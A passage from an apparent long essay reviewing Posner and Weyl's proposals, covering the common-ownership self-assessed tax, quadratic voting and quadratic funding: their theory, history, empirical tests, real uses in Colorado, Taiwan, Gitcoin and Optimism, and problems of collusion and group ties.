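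The same flaw affects a railway that needs hundreds of plots, which is a problem because assembling land is the standard argument for the COST. Posner and Weyl answer that buyers who want a single plot would keep owners honest about their prices, and the railway could then buy at those prices. That is plausible in a town where houses sell regularly, but less so for farmland that stays in a family for generations.

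### What has been tried

Denmark came close to the rule centuries ago with the Sound Dues, a toll on ships passing between the Baltic and the North Sea, which it abolished in 1857. In one form of the toll, a captain declared the value of his cargo and paid 1% to 2% of it, and the Danish Crown could buy the cargo at the declared value. This tested only part of the rule, because only the Crown could buy, and its right to do so was meant to stop captains from understating the value of their cargo, not to move goods to better owners.

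Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, proposed something similar for land in 1905. Owners would declare a value and pay tax on it, and the government could buy at that price. Taiwan, governed by the party Sun had founded, adopted a version for urban land in 1954. Posner and Weyl, drawing on research by the legal scholar Yun-chien Chang, report that self-assessment of this kind failed because owners knew the government would almost never buy and so declared values that were too low.

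With a 1% tax and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a purchase each year, an owner who lowers her declared price by $1,000 saves $10 a year in tax, while her expected loss from a sale at the lower price is only $1. The COST also lets private buyers purchase, which should make sales more likely. Taiwan's experience is therefore strong evidence against schemes in which only the government can buy, but weaker evidence against the COST.

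Private buyers have this right in some horse races. In a claiming race, each horse is for sale at a fixed price before the start. An owner who enters a very good horse in a race with a low price will probably win but may lose the horse, so most horses race against others of similar value. Some business partners agree to a related rule for splitting up, in which one names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Both arrangements show that people can accept naming a price at which they might have to sell. Neither includes an annual tax, and everybody agrees to the terms beforehand.

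Blockchains, shared digital ledgers that can transfer property automatically, make the full rule easier to run. In 2019 the artist Simon de la Rouviere released a digital artwork that is always for sale at its owner's declared price, and the owner pays the tax to de la Rouviere. *Unihedge* (2021) applies the rule to a prediction market, in which people trade on the future value of an asset. Both projects use every part of the rule, but on assets where the objections to it are weakest. Digital tokens need no repairs and selling one forces nobody to move, so even a great success would be weak evidence about how the rule would work for houses.

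Posner and Weyl argue that private owners have not adopted the rule more widely because the benefit of easier resale would go to future buyers. Someone who sold her house subject to the rule would therefore earn less than by selling it outright, even if she kept the tax revenue. A company could capture the benefit of easier resale only by owning a large pool of assets and charging people a fee to take part. It might run a whole town's real estate this way, but would need a great deal of capital.

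A government does not have this problem, and in 2017 the US government had a good opportunity to try the depreciating license. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to let new users share the 3.5 GHz band, then used mainly by military radar. Its existing plan offered three-year licenses for more than 74,000 small areas, with no promise of long-term renewal. Milgrom and colleagues agreed with the industry that three years was too short to recover some investments, and proposed the depreciating license instead.

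They also proposed a version closer to the FCC's usual practice, similar to the auctioned license described earlier. The FCC would hold an auction every three years, and at a depreciation rate of 10% a year, the current holder would enter each one with a stake of about 70%.

The FCC chose a more conventional license. On October 23, 2018, it extended the term to ten years, made the licenses renewable and enlarged the areas to whole counties, according to TelecomTV's *FCC acts to increase investment and deployment in 3.5 GHz band* (2018). So no part of the rule was tested in this band. The FCC kept a free tier for unlicensed users, which is closer to the open access Geiser described.

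There are signs of industry influence. The law firm Kelley Drye's *FCC Adopts 3.5 GHz Band PAL Licensing Changes* describes a party-line vote for changes that the commercial mobile industry had sought. But the industry did not get everything it wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Final Licensing Rules for 3.5 GHz CBRS* (2018) explains that mobile companies had wanted license areas larger than counties, while smaller providers and industrial users had wanted to keep the original small ones. The FCC said it lengthened the license term because short licenses could discourage investment, a concern that Milgrom and his coauthors shared. Calling this obstruction would require evidence that the commissioners understood the depreciating license, thought it better, and dropped it under pressure.

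## Why quadratic voting prices votes by their square

The COST is meant to get owners to reveal what a property is worth to them, and quadratic voting has a similar aim for public decisions. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl 2015) illustrates what majority rule misses with the example of a town deciding whether to build a park. The park would be worth $100 to each of 10,000 residents, while 11,000 others would each pay $2 to avoid it. The majority blocks the park, although building it would bring a net gain of $978,000.

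Asking people how much they care would not help, because somebody who would pay $10 for the park could just as easily claim $100. Selling votes at a flat price of $1 would also fail. Suppose one resident, Pro, would gain $1,000 from a project, and each of twenty-one others, the Cons, would lose $50. Everyone thinks that one more vote shifts the chance of winning by one percentage point. A vote is then worth $10 to Pro, who buys many, but only $0.50 to each Con, so the Cons buy none. Pro wins, although the Cons would lose $1,050 in total, which is more than Pro would gain.

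### The rule

Under quadratic voting, people can buy as many votes as they like, for or against, but each person pays the square of the number of votes they buy. The side with more votes wins.

| Votes | Total cost | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 8 | 64 | 15 |
| 16 | 256 | 31 |

Each vote costs a fixed amount more than the one before. The sixteenth vote costs about twice as much as the eighth, which costs about twice as much as the fourth.

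To see why this matters, take a voter who would gain *u* dollars if her side won. Let *p* be her marginal pivotality, the chance, as she sees it, that one more vote changes the outcome. An extra vote is then worth *pu* to her, and she keeps buying until the next one costs more than that. If she can buy fractions of a vote, the marginal cost at *v* votes is 2*v*, the derivative of *v*². She therefore stops where *pu* = 2*v*, which gives

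*v* = *pu*/2.

A voter who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If *p* is the same for everybody, the vote total is *p*/2 times the total value of the measure, counting losses as negative, so the measure passes exactly when its supporters gain more than its opponents lose. In the example above, Pro would buy 5 votes and each Con a quarter of a vote, so the Cons would win 5.25 to 5.

Suppose a measure is worth $2 to each of three voters and would cost a fourth voter $8. It passes under majority rule, at a net loss of $2. Under quadratic voting with *p* = 0.2, each person buys 0.1 vote per dollar of value. The supporters cast 0.2 votes each, or 0.6 in all, and the opponent casts 0.8 against, so the measure fails. Each supporter pays $0.04 and the opponent pays $0.64.

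Posner and Weyl would return the money to the voters in equal shares, which here come to $0.19 each. A supporter ends up $0.15 ahead in cash but loses a measure worth $2 to her. In a group of four, a voter would get back a quarter of her own payment, which makes votes too cheap. Other versions avoid this by giving each voter a share of only what the others paid.

The assumption that *p* is equal for everyone is also least plausible in a group this small. Posner and Weyl point out that an extreme voter knows she is extreme, while moderate voters expect the others to be moderate too. The extreme voter therefore thinks a tie is less likely than they do, and buys fewer votes for each dollar she has at stake. If the opponent in the example bought fewer than 0.075 votes per dollar at stake, she would cast fewer than 0.6 votes and the measure would pass.

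### Why no other power works

Suppose that *v* votes cost *v* to the power *k*. The marginal cost is then *k* times *v* to the power *k* − 1. Setting this equal to *pu* makes the number of votes proportional to

*u* to the power 1/(*k* − 1).

Votes are proportional to value only when *k* = 2, which makes that exponent 1. The table compares three values of *k* for the same four voters and for a second case in which the opponent would lose only $4. Each supporter's purchase counts as one unit, so the supporters always have 3 units in total. The measure should fail in the first case and pass in the second.

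| *k* | Opponent would lose $8 | Opponent would lose $4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Fails, 16 to 3 | Fails, 4 to 3 (wrong) |
| 2 | Fails, 4 to 3 | Passes, 3 to 2 |
| 3 | Passes, 3 to 2 (wrong) | Passes, 3 to 1.4 |

A lower power gives people with strong feelings too much influence. At *k* = 1.1, somebody who cares four times as much as a neighbor buys about a million times as many votes. As *k* falls toward 1, the most intense voter decides everything, much as Pro did when votes had a flat price. Strong feelings hardly count when the power is high. At *k* = 11, the same person buys only 15% more votes, and as *k* grows without limit, the rule approaches one person, one vote.

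Weyl and Steven Lalley, a statistician at the University of Chicago, turned this argument into a theorem. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl 2018) proves that, if all voters agree on *p*, only a quadratic price leads them to choose the better alternative for every possible set of values. Any other price leads to the right decision in many cases but not all.

### What happens when pivotality differs

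*p* varies between voters because each voter's purchase affects how close the contest is. Buying a small fraction of a vote barely changes the total, but a voter who buys enough to wipe out most of the other side's lead creates a near-tie, in which her next vote is much more likely to matter. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, worked out how self-interested voters would act if they took this into account.

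In the model, *N* voters choose between two alternatives. Each voter's value is drawn independently at random from the same distribution. Everyone knows the distribution, but each voter knows only her own value. A clear lead decides the outcome fully, while a near-tie produces an outcome between the two alternatives, as when a narrow winner has to form a coalition with some of the losers. Lalley and Weyl looked for an equilibrium, a pattern of vote purchases in which no voter could do better by changing only her own.

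In the balanced case, the average value is zero, so neither side has more at stake on average. Voters then buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their values, and the number each one buys shrinks as *N* to the power −1/4. If voters buy *b* votes per dollar of value, random differences among *N* voters spread the total over a range of about *b*√*N*, so the chance of a near-tie is proportional to 1/(*b*√*N*). Voters buy in proportion to that chance, so *b* is also proportional to 1/(*b*√*N*). Therefore *b*² is proportional to 1/√*N*, and *b* is proportional to *N* to the power −1/4. With 10,000 times as many voters, each one buys a tenth as many votes and pays a hundredth as much.

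Usually one side has more at stake on average. Suppose it is the supporters. In a large group of *N* voters, their lead settles near a fixed number of votes that doesn't depend on *N*, so a typical voter buys only about 1/*N* of a vote. If the lead were much smaller, it could not last, because many opponents would find it worth paying to overturn it. If it were much larger, no opponent would try, so supporters would feel safe and buy fewer votes, and the lead would shrink.

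The lead therefore settles at a size that only an opponent at the far end of the range would pay to overturn alone. The probability that such an extremist appears and flips the result is roughly a constant divided by *N*. That small risk is the main reason supporters keep buying votes. If the outcome changes gradually enough with the vote margin near a tie, the equilibrium may not include extremists.

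Lalley and Weyl proved that quadratic voting is asymptotically efficient in all these cases. As the number of voters grows, the expected loss from wrong decisions approaches zero as a share of the total value at stake. This is a strong result for such a simple rule, since the organizer needs no information about the voters' values.

The theorem does not guarantee that the loss in dollars disappears. When extremists are possible, going from a thousand voters to a million makes an upset a thousand times less likely, but an upset then harms about a thousand times as many people. The expected total loss therefore stays roughly constant, while the average loss per person falls. The theorem also doesn't specify how large a group has to be. Lalley and Weyl use numerical work on smaller groups to address this. In that work, quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percent of the achievable welfare,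 while majority rule could lose nearly all of it.

The model leaves out the effort of voting, which is a harder problem. A voter who buys *v* = *pu*/2 votes can expect a benefit of *puv*, or 2*v*², for a payment of *v*². Her net gain is therefore *v*², the same as her payment, and both shrink toward zero as the group grows. In a large election, even a minute of a purely self-interested voter's time would be worth more to her than she could expect to gain by voting. People do vote in large elections, but probably for reasons the model does not include, and those reasons may not lead them to buy votes in proportion to their values.

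*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extended the efficiency result to choices among any number of alternatives. Voters can buy votes for or against each alternative, and the winner is determined partly by chance. With two alternatives, a lead of three votes gives about a 95% chance of winning. Voters need to be able to vote against an alternative, because otherwise the group can settle on a worse one.

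Eguia and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism can be inefficient in small groups, when people's preferences are correlated, or when voters collude. Their proof also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everybody. They therefore think the result is more relevant to large groups of companies or shareholders than to citizens with unequal wealth, and they do not recommend the mechanism as a democracy's main way of deciding ideological questions.

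### Where the idea came from

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that people could always gain by misreporting what a public good was worth to them. In *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, Tideman and Plassmann (2016) describe quadratic voting as the latest in a series of answers to Samuelson, all based on charging people for the cost their choices impose on others. Vickrey gave the first in 1961, an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the person who missed out.

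Edward Clarke applied the principle to public decisions in 1971. Under his rule, each voter states a dollar value and pays only if her statement changes the result. She then pays the net loss that the change causes everyone else. In the example with four voters, the opponent blocks a measure worth $6 to the others, so she pays $6 and they pay nothing. Each voter does best by stating her true value, whatever the others state, which quadratic voting does not guarantee. But the payments can be large, and the organizer cannot simply return the money to the voters, because they could then gain by misstating their values to increase the refund.

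Later in the 1970s Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, proposed charging each voter for the harm she could expect to cause others, whether or not she ended up causing it. This gives a second explanation for the square. Suppose a voter states a value of *X*. She changes the result only if the others lean the opposite way by less than *X*. In a large group, every margin in that range is about equally likely, so her chance of changing the result is proportional to *X*. When she does change it, the others lose *X*/2 on average. The expected harm is therefore proportional to *X*². But to set the charge exactly, the organizer would have to know what the voters believe about one another.

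Theodore Groves and John Ledyard were apparently the first to suggest quadratic prices for collective decisions, in 1977. Their scheme was for choosing the amount of a public good, such as the size of a park, and its theory assumed that participants knew one another's preferences. The scheme could also leave some people worse off than if they had not taken part.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser replaced money with points in 1979. In their scheme, the government proposes amounts of several public goods, and every citizen divides a fixed number of points among them to push each amount up or down. Each push equals the square root of the points spent on it. The government then revises the amounts and asks again, until the pushes cancel out. Under ordinary point voting, people usually do best by putting all their points on one issue. The square root gives them a reason to spread their points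 according to how much they care about each issue. Hylland and Zeckhauser also gave the first version of the argument that the rule must be quadratic.

Weyl arrived at that argument independently, and in 2012 he proposed quadratic prices for yes-or-no decisions, which are much more common in politics than choices of amount. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang developed a similar rule around the same time, but it required the organizer to know how widely voters' values varied. Weyl's version doesn't require this information because it calculates the price only from the square of the votes.

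### Money or voice credits

If people pay for votes with money, quadratic voting measures their willingness to pay, which depends on their wealth. Suppose two people care equally about a new law, but a dollar matters only a tenth as much to the richer one. She is willing to pay ten times as much for the same benefit, so she buys ten times as many votes.

Posner and Weyl reply that the rich could not use this advantage simply to take money from the poor. They imagine a law that takes $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gives $50 to everyone in the richest 1%. A rich voter would pay at most $49 to get it passed, which buys 7 votes. There are fifty poorer voters for each rich one, and if each of them spends 25 cents on half a vote, together they cast 25 votes against the law.

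Posner and Weyl applied quadratic voting to Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California in 2008 with 52% of the vote. They suppose that the supporters who made up the winning margin, about 8% of voters, would each have paid $6,000 for the ban, and that the 4% or so most affected by it would each have paid $20,000 to stop it. If each voter thinks one more vote has a one in a thousand chance of changing the result, each of these supporters buys 3 votes and each of the opponents buys 10, so the ban fails. But the $20,000 is a guess about how much these opponents could afford as well as how much they wanted to stop the ban. Posner and Weyl concede that the ban would still have passed if gay and lesbian Californians had been too few or too poor.

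Voice credits remove this advantage of wealth. Every voter receives the same number to spend across several decisions, and casting n votes on a decision still takes n² credits. In their shorter paper, Lalley and Weyl used credits and assumed that voters face so many small decisions that a saved credit is always worth about the same. Under that assumption, the earlier derivation still works, with values measured in credits.

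On a single ballot where unspent credits expire, voters have no reason to save. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and expects the votes on two issues to be equally close. If the issues are worth $3 and $4 to her, her best choice is to cast 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits. A voter with $30 and $40 at stake makes the same choice, because only the ratio matters. A third voter, who has $1 at stake on the second issue and no interest in the first, puts all 100 credits on the second and casts 10 votes. If she and the $40 voter disagree, she wins by 10 votes to 8.

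Credits therefore show which issues matter most to each voter, but not how much one voter has at stake compared with another, so the rule is no longer guaranteed to maximize total value. Tideman and Plassmann say the same of Hylland and Zeckhauser's point system, which would be fully efficient only if a point happened to be worth the same amount of money to everyone. They still find equal points attractive, since it is much easier to give people equal points than equal wealth. Many people would give up guaranteed efficiency for equal points in an election, but supporters of voice credits should not then cite the efficiency theorem as if voters were paying with money.

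### Quadratic funding

Quadratic voting needs a list of proposals to vote on. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, adapted it to cases where anyone can suggest a project and people support it with donations. Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. If the donors to a project give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

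Each donor in effect buys √*c* votes for *c* dollars, and the project receives the square of its total votes in dollars. A sponsor or the government pays whatever the donations don't cover. If one donor gives $100, the project gets $100, with no subsidy. If a hundred donors give $1 each, it gets $10,000.

The subsidy is meant to prevent free riding. Suppose ten people who benefit equally from a project each give it $1, and the subsidy brings the total to $100. If one of them gives another cent, the project receives about ten cents more. She therefore pays a tenth of the cost of the extra funding and gets a tenth of the benefit. Without the subsidy, she would pay the full cost for the same share of the benefit.

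The general proof follows the same logic. A donor keeps giving until her own benefit from one more dollar of funding equals her share of its cost, which is the square root of her contribution divided by the sum of the square roots of all contributions. These shares add up to 1, so when everyone stops giving, the last dollar of funding brings the donors a combined benefit of one dollar. This is Samuelson's condition for the right amount of a public good.

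The proof does not consider who pays the subsidy, which is $90 of the $100 in the last example. If citizens pay it through taxes, take that cost into account, and can also pay to reduce a project's funding, then funding stops too early. Another dollar would still produce roughly $2 of benefit. Buterin and colleagues expect this problem to be smaller when a philanthropist pays.

But a philanthropist's budget is limited. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe how the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin adapted the formula to a fixed pool of money, usually $50,000 to $200,000 a round. Gitcoin calculates the subsidy each project should receive, then scales all the subsidies by the same factor to fit the pool. Suppose two projects each raise $100, one from a hundred people who give $1 each and the other from four people who give $25 each. The formula awards them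 subsidies of $9,900 and $300. If the pool holds only $5,100, they receive $4,950 and $150.

With a fixed pool, every extra dollar for one project comes out of another's subsidy, so the original proof no longer applies. Miller and colleagues also proved that even the unscaled formula gives a project too much if its donors care about one another's benefits as well as their own.

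## How quadratic voting has performed, and the problem of groups

Under quadratic voting, a minority should win only when it cares enough. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez tested this on four measures proposed for California's November 2016 ballot. The measures dealt with bilingual teaching, police reports to immigration authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects.

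In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants said how they would vote on the four measures and divided 100 points among the measures by importance. About half then voted under a simplified quadratic rule. They could cast one ordinary vote on every measure, or vote on only three, two or one, with each vote counting as 1.2, 1.5 or 2 votes respectively. The other half used storable votes, a simpler rule that gives everyone one ordinary vote per measure and one bonus vote to add to any measure. For each measure that passed, the researchers promised $250 to an organization that supported it.

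After unusable answers were removed, the quadratic group had 313 people and the other had 306. Neither rule changed the result on any measure. The immigration measure came closest, failing in the quadratic group by 136 votes to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

One election is too little to judge a voting rule by, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 more by drawing new electorates at random from the same participants. A minority won at least one measure in 30% of the quadratic elections, averaged over four assumptions about how people cast their votes. Casella and Sanchez also scored each rule on a scale where 0% is the average result of coin tosses and 100% means that the side with more points won every measure. Quadratic voting scored 98% and majority rule 94%.

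Majority rule had left little room for improvement, and quadratic voting achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain. But the difference in scores was not statistically significant, and total welfare was lower than under majority rule in 31% of the simulated elections where a minority won something, or 36% when the simulation used the ballots people had actually cast. Part of the trouble was that participants concentrated their votes too much. Four in ten put everything on one measure, although their own points implied that only 24% should have.

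The results also depended on the sample. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the preferences of both groups and simulated the voting, quadratic voting scored 97%, storable votes 94% and majority rule 89%. In these simulations, only 13% of the quadratic elections that the minority won lowered welfare. Storable votes, which use a single bonus vote and are much easier to explain, achieved more than half of quadratic voting's improvement over majority rule.

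Two features of the test favored quadratic voting. Everyone had the same 100 points, so nobody could have more at stake overall than anyone else, which hid the main weakness of voice credits. The simulations also assumed that each person's preferences were independent of everyone else's, but real minorities with strong feelings often know one another and can plan their votes together.

### Quadratic ballots in opinion surveys

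Researchers have tested quadratic ballots on more people in surveys, where the answers have no binding effect. Surveys usually use a Likert scale instead, on which people rate each proposal from, say, "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". Because people can give as many strong answers as they like, many give them to almost everything.

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, collected about 3,200 completed surveys on ten American policy proposals. They randomly assigned people to a seven-point scale, a quadratic ballot with 100 credits, or both in turn. Among those who did both, 13% gave the strongest possible rating to at least eight of the ten proposals, but only 7% cast three or more votes on that many. People using the quadratic ballot revised their answers about five times on average, compared with once for people using the scale. Those who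 cast four or more votes for a proposal were more likely to ask how to take action on it than those who cast three, though the scale had grouped them together.

Asking for information takes little effort, so Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, looked at what people would give up. They surveyed 3,551 Americans from a representative panel and let them donate part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later they invited some of the same people to write to their senators about the minimum wage and abortion. Quadratic votes predicted donations better than a Likert scale did. They also seemed to predict writing to senators better, but that sample was too small to show a reliable advantage over a Likert scale with an extra question about personal importance.

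The budget and the rising price both seem to matter. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *I can show what I really like*, ran two randomized experiments and argued that quadratic ballots are more accurate for learning people's priorities when resources are limited. The Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) then removed one feature at a time. In its preliminary results, neither a fixed budget with a flat price nor quadratic prices without a budget did better than a Likert scale.

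Surveys suggest that most people can manage quadratic voting, with some difficulty, although critics often call it too complicated for ordinary voters. In the study by Quarfoot and colleagues, 65% of people finished the quadratic survey, which came with a 90-second training video, and 68% finished the ordinary one. Quadratic respondents rated the experience 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the ordinary survey. Some apparently bought votes on issues they were neutral about to use up their credits. The gap in dropouts was larger in the study by Cavaillé and colleagues, where 6% dropped out of the quadratic version and 1% out of the others. Five extra points of dropouts is tolerable in a survey but would be a serious loss in an election, particularly if the people who gave up were mostly those with less education.

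### Advisory polls and binding decisions about money

Colorado's Democratic lawmakers have used a quadratic voting survey to decide which bills should get scarce state money. They introduced the survey in 2019 and used it on March 24, 2023 to rank 140 bills, according to KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023). Each lawmaker received a private link to a website run by RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes ideas from *Radical Markets*. RadicalxChange added up the votes, emailed the totals to the legislature and destroyed the individual ballots.

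The survey was advisory, since every bill still needed hearings, debates and an ordinary vote. The lawmakers used this as their defense when a nonprofit, the Public Trust Institute, sued them for voting in secret. In January 2024 the Denver District Court rejected that defense, holding in *Order Re* (2024) that ranking bills was part of making policy and that Colorado's open meetings law covers the whole process, not just the final decision. The judge called quadratic voting itself lawful and useful if lawmakers did it openly.

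That April the Democrats published individual lawmakers' votes for the first time, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). It is unclear whether those votes were still quadratic, because KUNC described the same survey with the secrecy removed, while Goodland wrote in *The votes are in* that a new process had replaced the quadratic system. Colorado is a poor example of obstruction, since the party in power adopted the reform within a year of the book's publication and the reform ran into trouble over a transparency law.

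Taiwan has used quadratic voting in its Presidential Hackathon, a government contest for projects that improve public services. In 2020 Weyl, one of the method's inventors, said Taiwan had used the book's ideas more thoughtfully than anywhere else, but his praise does not show that the method picked better projects than a show of hands would have. A small trial in Harlem, where residents voted on local spending proposals, did not show that it led to better choices either. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* judged the method secure and practical, but RadicalxChange was promoting it.

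Quadratic voting has been used for binding decisions mostly by blockchain organizations, which can change their rules quickly and have money to give away. Optimism, a blockchain network, pays projects for useful work they have already done, and a selected group of voters decides how to divide the money. Optimism used quadratic voting in its first round, the average of the votes in its second, and versions of the median in its third and fourth, according to *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

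The switch does not prove that quadratic voting failed, and the replacements also have weaknesses. If a project's average leaves out people who gave it nothing, opponents can lower the average by giving almost nothing. Ten opponents can nearly halve the average of a project that ten others support.

Gitcoin's funding rounds, which adopted quadratic funding soon after its invention, are the longest-running binding use. The objection about wealth applies here more than in Colorado, because donors spend their own money rather than equal credits. The square root reduces the advantage of the rich but doesn't remove it. A person who gives $100 has the influence of ten people who give $1 each, while under ordinary matching she would have the influence of a hundred.

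### Sixteen credits or four

The price of a vote depends on how many votes the same person has already cast. One person pays 16 for four votes, while four people who cast one vote each pay 4 in total. In general, *n* people who share *v* votes equally pay *v*²/*n* between them, so a group can always buy the same number of votes for less than a person acting alone.

This creates an opportunity to buy votes. Suppose a voter has bought three votes with money. Her fourth would cost her 7, but a neighbor who doesn't care about the issue could cast his first for 1. If she pays him 4 to vote her way, he makes 3 and she saves 3.

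Defenders of quadratic voting can reply that majority rule gives her an even stronger reason to bribe him, because she has no legal way to cast a second vote. The secret ballot and laws against bribery protect both systems, since a buyer who cannot see the ballot cannot be sure of getting what she paid for. Legislators' votes should not be secret, because the public has a right to know how they vote. But the open ballots that the Denver judge required would also let lawmakers check that their colleagues had kept a bargain.

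Equal voice credits do not prevent such bargains, as Yu and colleagues showed in their analysis of Optimism. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each, and each cares only about a different project. If they vote independently, each puts all 100 credits on her own project and gives it 10 votes. If they agree to split their credits equally between the two projects, each project receives √50 votes from each voter, or about 14.1 in total. Each project gets 41% more votes, and neither voter spends any extra credits.

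The gain grows with the size of the group. If *n* voters with *n* favorite projects all split their credits evenly among those projects, each project receives 10√*n* votes, so four voters can double the support for their projects and a hundred can multiply it by ten. Such deals put people who vote alone at a disadvantage, but if everybody joined one, nobody would gain an advantage over anyone else.

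A cheat can get the same discount alone by opening several accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Fake voters also threaten majority rule, but quadratic funding adds a cash reward. Under the basic formula, someone who splits a $100 gift to her own project among a hundred accounts collects the $9,900 subsidy meant for a project with a hundred small donors. A fixed subsidy pool limits how much she can take, but she still has a reason to cheat.

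Reliable identity checks would stop this. Optimism chooses its voters, and Gitcoin uses technical tools to find false accounts. But no identity check can stop a hundred real people from supporting a friend's project. It isn't obvious that anyone should stop them, since the formula is also meant to bring people together to support a common cause.

### Weyl's criticism of his own theory

In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl argued that this difficulty was a fundamental problem for the book. The book's mathematics assumes that people care only about the decision at hand and their own money, an assumption economists call quasi-linear utility. This is roughly right when goods are private and one person's spending does little for anybody else.

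*Radical Markets* proposed quadratic voting and the COST for cases of increasing returns, in which people can achieve more together than the sum of what they could achieve separately. People who live in the same city or work for the same business share many such benefits. Even a selfish person then has reason to care how much money her neighbors have, because they will spend some of it on things she also enjoys. Weyl concluded that the theory's assumptions ruled out the goods it was designed to provide.

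Couples are the extreme case, because they share most of what they buy. Weyl asked whether romantic partners should be inside or outside the square root, meaning counted as one voter or two. If two partners each spend 50 credits on a proposal, it gets 14.1 votes when they are counted separately and 10 when they are counted together. He thought the right answer for couples, co-workers and members of the same religion was almost always somewhere in between. Quadratic voting cannot be used to find that answer, because its only inputs are names and credits. He expected that, without a correction, tight cliques would dominate, much as special interest groups do now.

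He therefore thought "collusion" was often the wrong word. People who vote together because they share a school or a church are not cheating. He thought designers should worry less about conflict between selfish individuals than about conflict between groups whose members favor one another.

Auctions have the same flaw, and the COST is based on the idea of an auction. Weyl imagined four bidders for a work of art. Two are colleagues who would hang it in their shared office, the third is a local gallery they both donate to, and the fourth is the government of a developing country that wants the work returned. Each colleague would be almost as happy if the other won, and both would much prefer the gallery to the foreign government. The government is in effect bidding against a team, so the highest bid does not show who values the work most.

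He drew similar lessons for other chapters. The book proposed paying the revenue from the COST to individuals, although communities create much of the value of property and could spend the money on public goods. Its plan to pay people for their data treated data as one person's property, although most data reveals something about several people. Weyl traced these mistakes to a habit among economists of seeing individuals and the state but little in between, and he linked that habit to a wider complaint about technocracy.

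He did not withdraw the proposals. He still considered many of them real advances and wanted people to keep experimenting. He wrote that he knew of no large-scale harm from their use, but in 2020 most uses were small or advisory, so organized groups had little reason to exploit the rules.

### Discounting support from connected people

Miller and colleagues, including Weyl, expressed this criticism mathematically for quadratic funding. Suppose ten donors benefit equally from a project, and each values every other donor's benefit one-ninth as much as her own. The other nine donors' combined benefit then counts as much to her as her own, so she donates as if her benefit were twice as large. Because all ten do this, funding continues until the last dollar brings only 50 cents of benefit.

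Miller and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how this hurts other projects when the pool is fixed. One project benefits two people, and another benefits only one person, whose many friends donate to it for his sake. As the number of friends grows, his project takes nearly the whole pool, although it does less good than the other.

Their fix, connection-oriented quadratic funding, rewards agreement between groups rather than individuals. In the ordinary formula, every pair of donors adds a subsidy equal to twice the square root of the product of their gifts. The new formula applies the same calculation to pairs of groups, leaving out anyone who belongs to both. The table shows what happens when four people give a project $25 each and each belongs to only one group.

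| Where the four donors come from | Ordinary subsidy | Connection-oriented subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| All from one group | $300 | $0 |
| Three from one group, one from another | $300 | $87 |
| Two from each of two groups | $300 | $100 |
| Four different groups | $300 | $300 |

It is hard to find out who is connected to whom. Gitcoin first looked at public blockchain records of events and memberships, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then tried grouping people who had supported exactly the same set of projects, but donors who were colluding could avoid being grouped by each adding a tiny donation to a different set of other projects. Finally, Gitcoin treated the donors to each project as a group. Someone who splits her donations equally between two projects counts as half a member of each group.

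The formula also had to change. An earlier version guaranteed that a group's subsidy would grow only with the square root of its members' gifts. But Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the formula discounted almost every donation, and projects ended up with very similar amounts. Staff and organizers worried that good projects no longer stood out, so Miller and colleagues dropped the guarantee.

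They reported in 2025 that Gitcoin had hosted 38 funding rounds since late 2023, distributing about $4.5 million. Each round's organizers could choose the formula, and 32 rounds used the new one or a blend of new and old. Those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million, or 89% of the total.

Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six complained that the old formula rewarded popularity, and one said that some winners were better at marketing than at building things. All eight thought the new formula distributed money better. Half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because campaigning for donations no longer paid so well. One pointed out that the new formula also penalizes donors who independently reach the same conclusions about which projects are good.

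This shows that organizers preferred the new formula, but it doesn't show that the money did more good, because nobody compared what the projects achieved under the two formulas. One of the researchers had worked part-time at Gitcoin, and Weyl had helped invent both formulas. In the researchers' simulations of 25 donors in five groups, the new formula came closer to the best possible funding than the old one at every level of concern for others that they tried, even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom. But each simulation had a single project and no limit on the subsidy, so it left out the competition for a fixed pool that had caused the trouble at Gitcoin.

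Miller and colleagues suggest using the same discount in quadratic voting, by taking the square root of the funding that the new formula would award. They have not tested this in an election, where it would be harder to apply than on a crowdfunding site because the government would need to know which citizens belong together, and people would have a reason to hide their ties. The discount would also reduce the influence of the minorities that quadratic voting was supposed to help. The gay and lesbian Californians in Posner and Weyl's example of Proposition 8 felt strongly about the ban partly because it affected them as a group. Discounting their votes because they know and support one another could let the indifferent majority decide the outcome again.

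## Lobbying and the advantage of small groups

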